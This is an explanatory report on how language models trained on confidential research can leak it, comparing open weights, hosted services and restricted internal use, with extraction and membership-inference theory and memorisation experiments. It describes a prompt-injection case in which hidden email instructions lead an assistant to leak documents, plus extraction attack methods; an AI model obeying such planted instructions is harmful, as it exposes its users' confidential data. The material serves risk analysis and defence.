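# Models trained on confidential research: how leakage risk differs between public release and restricted use

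## Models trained on confidential research and the ways to release them

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text through training. A developer runs a very large collection of documents through the program and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts those documents well. Most of the documents come from the public web, books and open code. Some organisations add their own unpublished material, such as experiment reports, source code, design documents and long arguments between colleagues about why something broke. This material counts as confidential research if disclosing it would harm its owner or other people.

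A model trained on a laboratory's own records can save a new researcher from repeating an experiment that failed two years ago, but a competitor might get the same help from it. Whether a competitor can use the model depends on the release setting, meaning who may use the model, through what interface and under what conditions. A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, keep the model on a machine that only a dozen people on one project can reach, or choose one of several arrangements in between.

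### Training and retrieval

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The training software has the model predict the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. It repeats this across the whole collection, so a confidential memo in the collection also changes the weights. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of documents, so each document makes up a much larger share of the training data at this stage. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two typical uses inside companies: completing code with the help of internal repositories, and drafting documents to a house template.

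In retrieval, a search program finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds their text to the prompt, and the model uses that text to answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing from the documents is stored in them.

This difference determines where an organisation can control access. With retrieval, the search program can check a user's permission before fetching each document, and an administrator who deletes a document removes it from all later searches. A model's weights contain no separate file that anyone could delete or restrict to the personnel department, and every user queries a model trained on all the data. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on internal data, including its pay policies. Bob does not work in personnel and cannot open those files, but once he has access to the model he may get the policies out of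 it, deliberately or by accident while doing another task.

Retrieval can also leak confidential material. In another scenario from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to an email in which Bob has hidden instructions. The assistant fetches documents that Alice may read but Bob may not, and the draft carries their contents back to him in disguised form. A permission check that covered both of them would prevent this. Bhatt and colleagues still see reasons to train on confidential material. They argue that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval does, and that it lowers the cost of each answer because the prompt no longer has to carry the background. They work for Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning service to companies, so they are not neutral on the first point. The second follows almost directly from the shorter prompt.

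### Ways of leaking

A leak happens when a secret crosses the security boundary, the line around the people and systems allowed to hold it. A model adds several new crossing points, and it leaves the old ones open:

- A user gets the model to reproduce training text exactly or nearly so. Researchers call this extraction. It relies on memorisation, the storing of particular training examples in the weights.
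- A user gets the substance in other words. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a model can disclose a policy or a strategic plan without repeating a sentence of the document behind it.
- A user confirms that a given item was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference. A rival who already suspects that a laboratory tried some method would find a yes worth having.
- Someone steals the weights, and can then question the model without limit or supervision.
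- A rival collects the model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, a technique known as distillation. The rival may end up with abilities that the secret made possible without ever learning the secret.
- An authorised user learns something through the model, quite properly, and passes it on.

Short secrets are harder to protect than long ones. To steal a forty-page design for a training system, a thief needs to extract most of it accurately. That takes many requests, which show up in a log, and produces long stretches of text that a filter can match against the original. A one-sentence secret, such as the finding that a certain popular method stops working above a certain model size, fits into a single answer. It can be worded in many ways, so a filter that looks for matching text has nothing to match, and anyone who reads it can remember it. According to experts consulted for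 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, was small enough to leak in casual talk at a party.

Two things reduce the risk of leakage. First, an idea that occurs once in a huge collection may leave hardly any trace in the weights, although a finding that changed how a laboratory works will probably turn up repeatedly in reports, code comments and chat threads. Second, models produce many plausible guesses, and a user who does not already know the secret has a hard time telling it from one of them. A long passage of working code is easier to check because the user can run it.

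### Why AI companies guard their research

AI companies have a particular reason to worry about short secrets, because many of theirs are algorithmic insights, techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. In November 2026, it became clear how far a company will go to protect research.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw: metrics on the main stages of training, the computing power spent on each area, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between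 March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusion without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence under its right to strike out anything non-public, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. As with the one-sentence problem, a fair description of a small enough secret discloses it.

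The chair of the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked for the full text. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same heading and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that the case for not publishing material does not justify refusing to show it to a committee in confidence. The choice between public release and restricted use arises here for a document, as it does for models.

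Outsiders cannot judge whether each redacted passage would have helped a rival, and a company has other motives for keeping its numbers private. But Anthropic accepted a loss of credibility and friction with a parliament rather than let more people see the material, which suggests that it placed a high value on confidentiality. A model trained on similar records would contain some of the same information and could reveal it in answers to users' questions.

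### Five release settings

A developer can make a model public in two ways. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. In a public hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's computers and anyone can send prompts to the model. Restricted use is limited to named and vetted people or organisations, and this access can be broader or narrower. The table lists the settings from most to least exposed.

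| Release setting | Who can ask | How often | What the developer can log | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Without limit, on their own machines | Nothing | No |
| Public hosted service | Anyone who signs up | Up to the service's limits and the user's budget | Every prompt and answer | Yes, from one user or from all |
| Vetted outside customers | People and organisations that pass checks | As above, sometimes with a cap on the number of users | Every prompt and answer, unless the customer has an exemption | Yes |
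| All staff | Every employee | As often as the company's computers allow | Everything | Yes |
| One compartment | People on the list for one project | As above, but with far fewer people | Everything | Yes, by striking a name off the list |

The largest difference is between the first row and the rest, because a developer can't cut off access to weights that someone else has copied. The developer of a hosted model can, and Anthropic did so in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving foreigners access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company shut off all access to both late on a Friday evening. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Shutting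 off access only stops new queries, however, and Fable 5 had already been open to the public for three days, so its users kept whatever they had learned from it.

Logging does not always differ between public release and restricted use. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's page of rules for its most capable systems, sets the same default for the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. The company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems scan them for harmful content. Some business customers can get an exemption, under which the company stores nothing. Logs also help only if someone looks for the right thing in them. A technical question about how best to train a model contains nothing harmful, so a scanner built to catch weapons or hacking would be unlikely to flag it.

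The degree of vetting also varies widely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on certain models for security professionals. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier with a passport or similar document and perhaps a live selfie, and the company aims to decide within two days. That tier has no default limit on users. The next tier admits only organisations, with up to 75 approved users each. The top tier allows 25, and Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth together with the US government. The company can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. An approved firm that provides a managed service must have its own staff operate the model, and may give clients finished work but never the model's raw output. Enrolled customers must normally accept data retention, but those that already have an exemption may keep it for internal use,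 so a trusted operator can leave less of a record than an ordinary subscriber.

Much less is known about use inside the companies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they acknowledge a significant gap in public information about how companies arrange it. They recommend giving staff different levels of access according to need and possibly security clearance. A large company may have thousands of employees, many more than a 25-person team at a vetted customer, so the order of the table is only approximate here. Employees are under contract and work on company equipment, which gives some protection against leaks, but they also change jobs.

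A compartment is a subdivision whose secrets only listed people may see. If a model is trained only on one compartment's documents, and only people allowed to read all of those documents can use it, its answers reveal nothing they were not already allowed to know. Someone could still steal the weights, and an authorized user could still share secrets with others. If all staff can use the same model, its answers could reveal secrets to people who are not allowed to see them, as in the case of Bob and the pay policies.

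### Secrecy and misuse

Developers restrict access to a model because it may contain confidential information or because people could misuse it to cause harm. These two reasons are easily confused. Leakage concerns the first, but the best-documented restricted-use programmes exist to prevent misuse.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show that a company can restrict a model for reasons other than protecting confidential research. The June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explained that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Anthropic therefore passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, and offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The November versions follow the same plan, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again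 describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Restricting Mythos would make little sense as a way to protect research secrets in its weights, since the public can question the same model under the name Fable. Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology, not questions about how Anthropic trains its models.

A developer vetting applicants to prevent misuse wants to know whether they do honest work. Anthropic's programme asks for evidence such as professional certificates, business registration and past test reports. To protect a secret, the developer would have to ask what applicants are allowed to know and whom they work for. A rival AI company's security team might easily pass the first check but should fail the second.

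## Theory: how the risk depends on queries, users and access to the weights

Restricting a model to vetted users reduces the number of people who can question it, and usually the number of questions they send. A short probability calculation shows how much protection this gives, and that the advantage can disappear if the vetted users know more than outsiders do.

### Repeated queries

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a sampling program randomly draws one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can give a different answer each time, so a user who fails to get a secret on the first try may still get it by repeating the prompt.

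Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, built a measure around this, which they named (n, p)-discoverable extraction. The tester takes a passage from the training data and cuts it in two. The first part serves as the prompt, and the test is whether the model continues with the second part, word for word. Let p_z be the chance that a single query does so. One query then fails with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − p_z)^n. The passage counts as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the chance of at least one success reaches p:

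1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p

To find how many queries an attacker needs, rearrange this to (1 − p_z)^n ≤ 1 − p and take logarithms. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by log(1 − p_z) turns the inequality round:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

On average the first success comes after 1/p_z queries. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can instead calculate p_z by running the known passage through the model once and multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 answers for each, and the two methods agreed.

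Most earlier tests had used greedy sampling, which takes the most probable token at every step and so always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Such a test can class a passage as safe even though the model can reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy sampling got the next 36 tokens right, but the model ranked the correct 37th token second, so the greedy answer diverged from the passage there and never returned to it. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced all 50 remaining tokens with probability 16.2%. At that rate, reproducing them takes about six tries on average, and 17 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success.

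The larger tests used 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, an archive of company correspondence that formed part of the models' training data. For the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, greedy sampling extracted 1.3% of the passages, and unlimited random tries would extract 9.04%. For the 12-billion-weight version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy sampling therefore missed more than four fifths of the passages that a user could extract through repeated tries. It also ranked two models incorrectly, since Pythia 1B appeared to leak more than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy sampling but leaked less when repeated tries were counted.

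With so many tries, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 spam emails that the model had never seen. Even after 500,000 queries each, only 0.3% of these emails reached a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training passages.

One-shot tests can also overstate leakage. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a user needed more than 17 tries per passage before the share of passages with an even chance of extraction matched the greedy rate, and more than 169 tries before the share with near-certain extraction did. A developer that limits users to a handful of tries may therefore leak less than its one-shot tests suggest. Hayes and colleagues mention rate limits as a way to enforce this, but a developer that has published the weights cannot impose them.

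### Fifty operators and ten million strangers

Suppose one well-aimed query in a million reveals a particular secret. A query is well-aimed if it prompts the model for the passage containing the secret about as well as the passage's actual opening words would. The table compares three groups of users, using illustrative numbers.

| Who asks | Chance per query (p_z) | Well-aimed queries (n) | Chance that the secret comes out at least once |
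|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trusted operators, 100 queries each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| The public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |
| 50 operators who know the context | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 99.3% |

When p_z is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × p_z, the expected number of hits. This is 0.005 in the first row, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. Better-targeted queries that make p_z a thousand times larger raise the expected number of hits as much as sending a thousand times as many queries.

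A gain of that size is plausible because the chance p_z is a product of many smaller chances, one for each token. Suppose the secret passage begins with ten tokens, each of which the model would get right half the time. For an outsider, the model will produce all ten correctly once in 1,024 tries on average. An insider who knows the project's code name and the standard heading of its reports can type those ten tokens into the prompt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on a similar assumption, that more correct context never makes recovery less likely, and its experiments support this. The paper studies models that fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, but the same reasoning applies here.

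The third row describes a leak only if the operators are not allowed to read the original document, as with Bob and the pay policies. A large company should therefore worry mainly about the row for its own staff, many of whom know enough to ask good questions about projects they have no right to see.

Limiting the number of users reliably limits the number of queries, n, only if those users enter their prompts by hand. One user with a script can send 5,000 prompts in an afternoon. A cap on queries limits n directly.

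### What the example leaves out

Most public queries are about unrelated things, such as recipes and homework. If one public query in 10,000 is well aimed at the secret, then ten million queries contain only 1,000 useful ones, and the chance of a leak is 0.1%. That is lower than the 0.5% for the fifty operators, who may ask about the subject all day as part of their job. The 99.99% in the table applies only if the public is actively trying to extract the secret, or if the service is so large that a tiny fraction of its traffic amounts to millions of well-aimed prompts.

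The formula also takes p_z as known, but in practice nobody is sure whether a model has memorised a given secret. This uncertainty changes the estimated risk far more for the public than for the small group. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model never memorised the secret (so p_z is practically zero) and a 10% chance that it did, with p_z at one in 100,000. The average p_z is still one in a million. The risk from the fifty operators stays at about 0.5%, but the risk from the ten million public queries falls from near-certainty to 10%, because no number of queries will extract a secret the model doesn't contain. Tries are independent only for a fixed p_z, and not even then if one prompt is repeated under greedy sampling, since every try gives the same answer.

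Counting only exact matches underestimates the risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all answers that differ from the original in only a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model gave the exact text 14.3% of the time, and three near-identical versions together came to 35.8%. For some passages, including near-identical versions raised the estimated risk from zero to over 85%. Even this measure would miss most of the ways to word a one-sentence finding.

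Finally, a model may reveal a secret only to people who cannot use it. In the second row of the table, the secret appears about ten times in ten million answers. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often verify a phone number or credit card number using outside sources. A research finding is harder to tell from a plausible guess, except for insiders who know enough to judge it.

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, propose a standard that accounts for the attacker's skill. A service meets it at level b if every attacker who can only send prompts needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to get any protected string of a given length. One success per thousand queries corresponds to about level 10, and one per million to about level 20. Because the standard covers the best prompt anyone could write, it removes the difference between the first and third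 rows of the table, and a developer would have to assume the informed operator from the start. That assumption is right for a secret that staff must keep from each other, but it may be too pessimistic for one that must be kept only from outsiders.

### Leaks by people

A trusted operator who has properly learned a secret can pass it on without the model's help. The arithmetic is the same as for queries. If each of N people leaks with probability q in a year, and they do so independently, the chance of at least one leak in that year is

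1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 0.1%, this gives 4.9% for 50 people and 99.3% for 5,000. Over ten years the group of 50 reaches 39%.

Real values of q are hard to find. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated them from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. Grimes calculated a rate for each case from the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure. The rates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. The table shows the results of using these rates in the formula above.

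| Chance that one person leaks in a year | 50 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustrative) | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.0245% (highest estimate by Grimes) | 1.2% | 71% |
| 0.0004% (lowest estimate by Grimes) | 0.02% | 2.0% |

Grimes's own formula allows at most one expected leak a year, so it gives lower figures for large groups at the higher rates. The estimates are rough in any case. For the surveillance programme, Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the agency, most of whom probably knew nothing, which pushes the rate per person down. But all three secrets in the sample came out, and secrets that never did could not be included, which pushes the rate up.

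A deeper problem with applying these rates to an AI company is that the people who exposed the three scandals mostly acted on conscience. An engineer who takes a training method to a new employer has a different motive, probably a more common one, and the public may never hear of the leak. The lowest rate therefore looks far too low for secrets like training methods.

The assumption that users leak independently is also doubtful. A whole team may leave for a rival in the same month, or a round of dismissals may anger everyone at once. When people's risks rise and fall together, the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak, because leaks cluster in bad years. In the extreme case, where either everybody talks or nobody does, the group is no more likely to leak than one person. But the bad years are then worse, because several people confirm the same secret. Vetting helps if it lowers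 q, but a company that grows from 50 users to 5,000 will probably find it harder to vet each one as carefully.

Removing people from the list doesn't reduce the accumulated risk. In the original paper, Grimes calculated that the chance of exposure fell in later years as members of a conspiracy died. Grimes corrected this about five weeks later, because with the right formula for a changing group, the cumulative chance of exposure never falls. For a compartment, N should therefore include former members for as long as they remember something useful.

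### Whether the weights help

Anyone who holds the weights can do everything a user of the hosted model can, so having the weights cannot make an attack harder. For extraction, the weights remove the limit on n and can also reduce the number of tries needed. An attacker who sees only text has to sample answers at random, but one who sees the probabilities can use beam search, which keeps the most promising partial answers at each step and drops the rest. Cooper and colleagues designed a version of it for measuring risk that takes about as much compute as 20 random answers. In one of their examples it found most of the near-exact versions of a passage that the model produces about 1% of the time, while 20 random answers found none. The search needs only the passage's opening words, so an attacker could run it too, but would still have to recognise the right answer in the results.

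Researchers dispute whether access to the weights helps with membership inference. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) offered a proof that it does not. The proof concerns the loss, a number that is low when a model predicts a record well. They assumed that the probability of training producing a particular set of weights θ is proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the total loss on the training records and T describes how random the training is. Adding one record z to the training set multiplies e^(−L/T) by e^(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is the loss on z alone.

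An attacker can compare how probable the observed weights are with z in the training set and without it. The losses on all other records cancel, leaving ℓ and a threshold, which is roughly the loss one would expect on z from a model trained without it. If ℓ is well below the threshold, z was probably in the training set. The best possible attack therefore needs nothing from inside the model except the loss on z.

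The weak point is the assumption about training. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argued that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't produce weights with the assumed distribution. It takes a finite number of steps of a definite size, so the final weights also depend on the shape of the loss around them. They derived a new formula for the best attack, which contains the loss plus terms that can be computed only with access to the weights. These terms measure how far the record z would have moved the weights and whether the other records moved them in the same direction.

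Suri and colleagues built an attack from the formula and compared it with LiRA, a leading attack that uses only the model's outputs. On purchase records, at a 1% false alarm rate, the new attack identified 13.7% of the training records and LiRA identified 4.7%. The two were close on clothing images, and LiRA did slightly better overall on a task with handwritten digits.

These results come from tiny models, some with only six or 32 hidden units, because the calculation needs a lot of computing power for large ones. The attacker also had to know every other record in the training set, and the attack did much worse without that knowledge. In a separate comparison, an attack that had the same knowledge but didn't use the weights scored lower (0.737 against 0.791, where 0.5 is guessing), so the weights helped somewhat. Suri and colleagues present their method as a tool for auditors and don't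 claim that it makes a better attack. Their theory also relies on assumptions, for instance that removing one record leaves the shape of the loss unchanged.

The reply successfully challenges the proof, but it doesn't show that a thief with the weights of a large language model would learn much more about its training records. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) still relies on the 2019 result to set aside attacks that use the weights.

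Even if the 2019 proof held, it would not settle the question for hosted language models, because it assumes that the attacker can see the loss. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini and GPT-4 returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5 and Claude returned only text. A user of a text-only service has to reconstruct the loss by sampling. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) presents an attack that does this. According to the paper, the attack's main limitation is that it needs repeated queries, whereas someone who can see the probabilities needs a single pass.

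Withholding the weights may not always add much protection. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that an attack using only the model's text output matched or beat the best attacks with access to the model's internals on several tests. Better attacks that use the weights may be possible, though nobody has built them yet. Experiments, covered later, are a better guide here than theory.

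### Differential privacy

The calculations so far estimate a risk. Differential privacy sets a limit on one kind of risk, and the limit holds against any attacker. Let D and D′ be two collections of training documents that differ in one document, let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let S be any set of models that might result. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

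Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy loss is ε, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If both are zero, the document has no influence on the model. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, including the document can make any outcome at most e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely. A rival who is 50% confident that a certain document was in the training data can become at most 88% confident (odds of 7.4 to 1) by studying the model.

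A common way to achieve this is for the training program to work out how each document would change the weights, cap any large change at a fixed maximum, and add random noise to the total before applying it. The noise reduces the model's accuracy unless the developer compensates with more data.

The guarantee covers the weights, so it also covers anything computed from them. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) explains that the limit stays the same whether the owner answers unlimited queries or publishes the model. The release setting therefore hardly matters for a document with this protection.

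Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, studied models that are trained without noise and add randomness only when they answer. For some learning problems, this needs much less data than adding noise during training, but it protects the training data only while the weights stay secret. Each answer also leaks a little information, and the leakage adds up, so the owner has to limit the number of queries in advance.

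The budget can run out quickly. In one of van der Maaten and Hannun's tests, on simple models that recognise handwritten digits, adding noise during training became the better choice at around 80 predictions. A language model makes one prediction per token, so a single long answer can exceed that number. The exact figure will differ for language models, but it suggests that adding noise to predictions suits a few users with short questions. If those users pool their answers, a single budget has to cover all of them.

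### Secrets in many documents

The guarantee covers one document, but an important finding will usually appear in many. If a secret is spread over k documents, removing each one can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. These factors multiply, so removing all k documents can change the probability by a factor of at most e^(kε). The guarantee for the whole secret is therefore kε, which is weaker than the guarantee for one document.

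With ε = 2 and k = 20, the new value is 40, and e^40 is about 240,000,000,000,000,000, which is too loose a limit to rule anything out. Protection disappears well before the twentieth document. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret without the model, the guarantee for a single document keeps the chance below 7.4 in a million. With six documents the limit is 16%, and with seven it passes 100%. The failure allowance δ also grows. By the formula in *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021), a δ of 0.00001 becomes about 0.25 with six documents.

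These are ceilings, and the true risk may be much lower. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that, for repeated copies and one standard measure of memorisation, the simple kε rule is safe but somewhat overstates the risk. It also shows that when an attacker may submit m candidate answers, the risk of extraction stays below τ if nobody could have guessed the secret in advance with a probability above τ / (m × e^ε). For a 1% risk, ε = 2 and 5,000 candidates, that limit is about one in 3.7 million. For ten million candidates it is one in 7.4 billion. If the secret is spread over 20 documents, the limit for 5,000 candidates is about one in 10^23. A long random password is hard enough to guess to meet even that limit, but a finding that one of a few dozen known methods stops working at large scale is far too easy to guess, even when it appears in only one document.

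Liu and colleagues warn that differential privacy doesn't by itself prevent extraction. The guarantee limits how much more likely the training data makes an answer, so an answer that was already likely can remain likely. According to Che and colleagues, the known cases where extraction succeeds despite the guarantee involve secrets that were easy to guess in this way. This is a serious gap for copyright, since a model may reproduce a famous book regardless of how any one copy is handled. It matters less for confidential research, because a model that reveals a finding outsiders could have guessed gives away little beyond confirmation, though confirmation can save a rival an expensive experiment.

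An organisation could try to restore the guarantee by treating all documents about one project as a single record, or by setting ε to 0.1 so that twenty documents add up to 2. Either way, it has to know which documents contain the secret, which is hard in a laboratory's chat archive. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that ordinary language can't be divided up this way, because private information is spread across texts by many people and different secrets overlap in the same text.

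Even with careful labelling, differential privacy would conflict with the purpose of training on the research. The organisation wants the model to learn its findings, but differential privacy makes the model nearly the same as one trained without them. The guarantee applies equally to every user, so one strong enough to hide a finding from a rival would also hide it from the laboratory's own staff.

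## Laboratory experiments: what fine-tuned models reveal when questioned

The formulas above depend on the chance that one query reveals a secret, which experiments can estimate. Researchers fine-tune a model on documents they hold, question it, and compare its answers with the documents. Careful researchers also put the same questions to a model that was not trained on the documents, to account for lucky guesses.

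### Names in hospital records

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examines a leak that an organisation could easily overlook. The researchers fine-tuned models on tasks such as writing a follow-up plan from a hospital discharge summary. The summaries contained names, but the researchers masked them in the plans, so the task did not require the models to produce any.

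The experiments used about 30,000 synthetic financial documents, 2,553 German pathology reports and 26,306 German discharge summaries. Most tests used Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion weights, and others used models with up to 12 billion. The tester gave the model the 50 tokens that precede a name in a real document and checked whether the name appeared in the next 25. A stronger version of the test also supplied the name's first letter.

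For the one-billion-weight model, fine-tuning raised the number of correct names from 3,402 to 3,601 in the financial documents. The count stayed at one in the discharge summaries and zero in the pathology reports. With the first letter supplied, the count for the discharge summaries rose from 25 to 91 in one of five training runs, and to between 29 and 36 in the other four. No run produced more than 15 different names, the number the model produced before fine-tuning. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, with 8 and 12 billion weights, the counts fell after fine-tuning.

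Szep and colleagues consider these counts a lower bound because cleverer prompts extracted more. When the prompt described the exercise as data recovery, the number of different names from the collection that appeared anywhere in the answers rose from 1,334 to 17,725. But the same prompt raised the count from 719 to 17,282 for the model without fine-tuning, which had never seen the hospital's private records. Almost all of the increase must therefore come from the prompt making the model write more names, many of which happen to match those of people in the records.

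The study also compared differential privacy with three other ways to reduce leakage. Unlearning trains the finished model to give selected names a lower probability. Regularisation applies the same correction during fine-tuning. Preference training shows the finished model two versions of a text, one with names and one with the names masked, and rewards it for preferring the masked version.

| Training | Correct names, 1-billion-weight model | Correct names, 8-billion-weight model | Task score, 8-billion-weight model |
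|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25 | 83 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46 | 48 | 0.74 |
| Differential privacy | 27 | 50 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 29 | 51 | 0.64 |
| Regularisation | 6,841 | not tested | not tested |
| Preference training | 31 | 3 | 0.70 |

*Discharge summaries, with the first letter supplied. In the second column, the figures for ordinary fine-tuning, differential privacy, unlearning and preference training are averages over three to five runs. All other figures come from single runs.*

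According to Szep and colleagues, the best method cut direct leakage in the small model by about 40%, from 46 names to 27. That removed most of the increase from fine-tuning, since the model produced 25 names before it was trained on any records. Only preference training worked well on the larger model. It teaches a model to withhold names rather than removing them from the weights, so it may give less protection if someone obtains the weights. Regularisation made leakage much worse, for reasons the study doesn't fully explain.

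### Training choices that raise leakage

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, designed a measure that subtracts guessing more systematically. They split a collection at random into two halves and fine-tuned one model on each. For a sensitive item x, such as a phone number, they then calculated

advantage(x) = log p(x | model trained on x) − log p(x | model trained on the other half)

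and averaged it over the item's tokens. Both models can learn the usual format of a phone number, so that part cancels, and what remains comes from having seen the particular record.

Researchers tested models with 70 million to 8 billion weights on student essays containing personal details, synthetic files on job applicants, and real medical cases labeled with invented patient identifiers. In the medical test, they trained the model on complete cases, then gave it only the identifier and asked for the diagnosis, so it could answer correctly only from memory or by luck.

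Longer training made models memorise secrets much more strongly. Developers usually stop fine-tuning when the model no longer improves on documents held back for checking. In 35 pairs of runs on the applicant files, models stopped at that point gave a secret they had trained on 2.6 times the probability, on average, of one they had not seen. With further training, the ratio rose to 111.6. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attribute this to models first learning what the documents have in common and then, if training continues, the details of each one.

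Small collections leak more because each document accounts for a larger share of the changes to the weights. In the runs with extended training, the ratio fell from about 5,500 with 20 applicants to 2.7 with 2,198. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, also increased memorisation. This happened even when models fitted their training data equally well, and the researchers could not explain why.

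Stopping training early protects unusual records least. In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a question about an applicant's favourite number, and the answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. Training on those 20 alone stopped after one pass because there was no general pattern to learn. When the 20 were mixed with ordinary examples, training continued for about ten passes because the ordinary examples kept the average improving. For the smallest model, this made the memorisation ratio 66 times as high, though results varied widely between runs.

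A rare finding in an archive of routine reports might be exposed in the same way, but two related results weaken the comparison. When the researchers hid medical cases among other material, the effect did not appear in models with one billion and eight billion parameters, which learned the routine examples within a pass or two. It also did not appear when the rare examples contained long passages of reasoning instead of short labels, and research reports look more like those long passages.

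Studies disagree on whether larger models memorise more, and differences in learning rate probably explain much of the disagreement. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on a million short passages, in a single pass. The share of passages a model could complete word for word grew roughly 4- to 16-fold over that range, depending on the type of text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in models whose training stopped at their best point. Borkar and colleagues report using one learning rate for all their models. In the essay tests, the largest model also memorised most when all sizes shared a rate, but not when it had a lower rate suited to its size.

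The type of text matters at least as much. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.015% of web passages, 2.56% of code passages and 4.59% of Enron emails. Borkar and colleagues found that memorised passages generally shared much more wording with the rest of the collection than other passages that were equally easy for the model to learn. A laboratory's code and templated reports probably resemble the emails more than the web pages. Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it, but a name can recur in many different sentences without any of those sentences being repeated.

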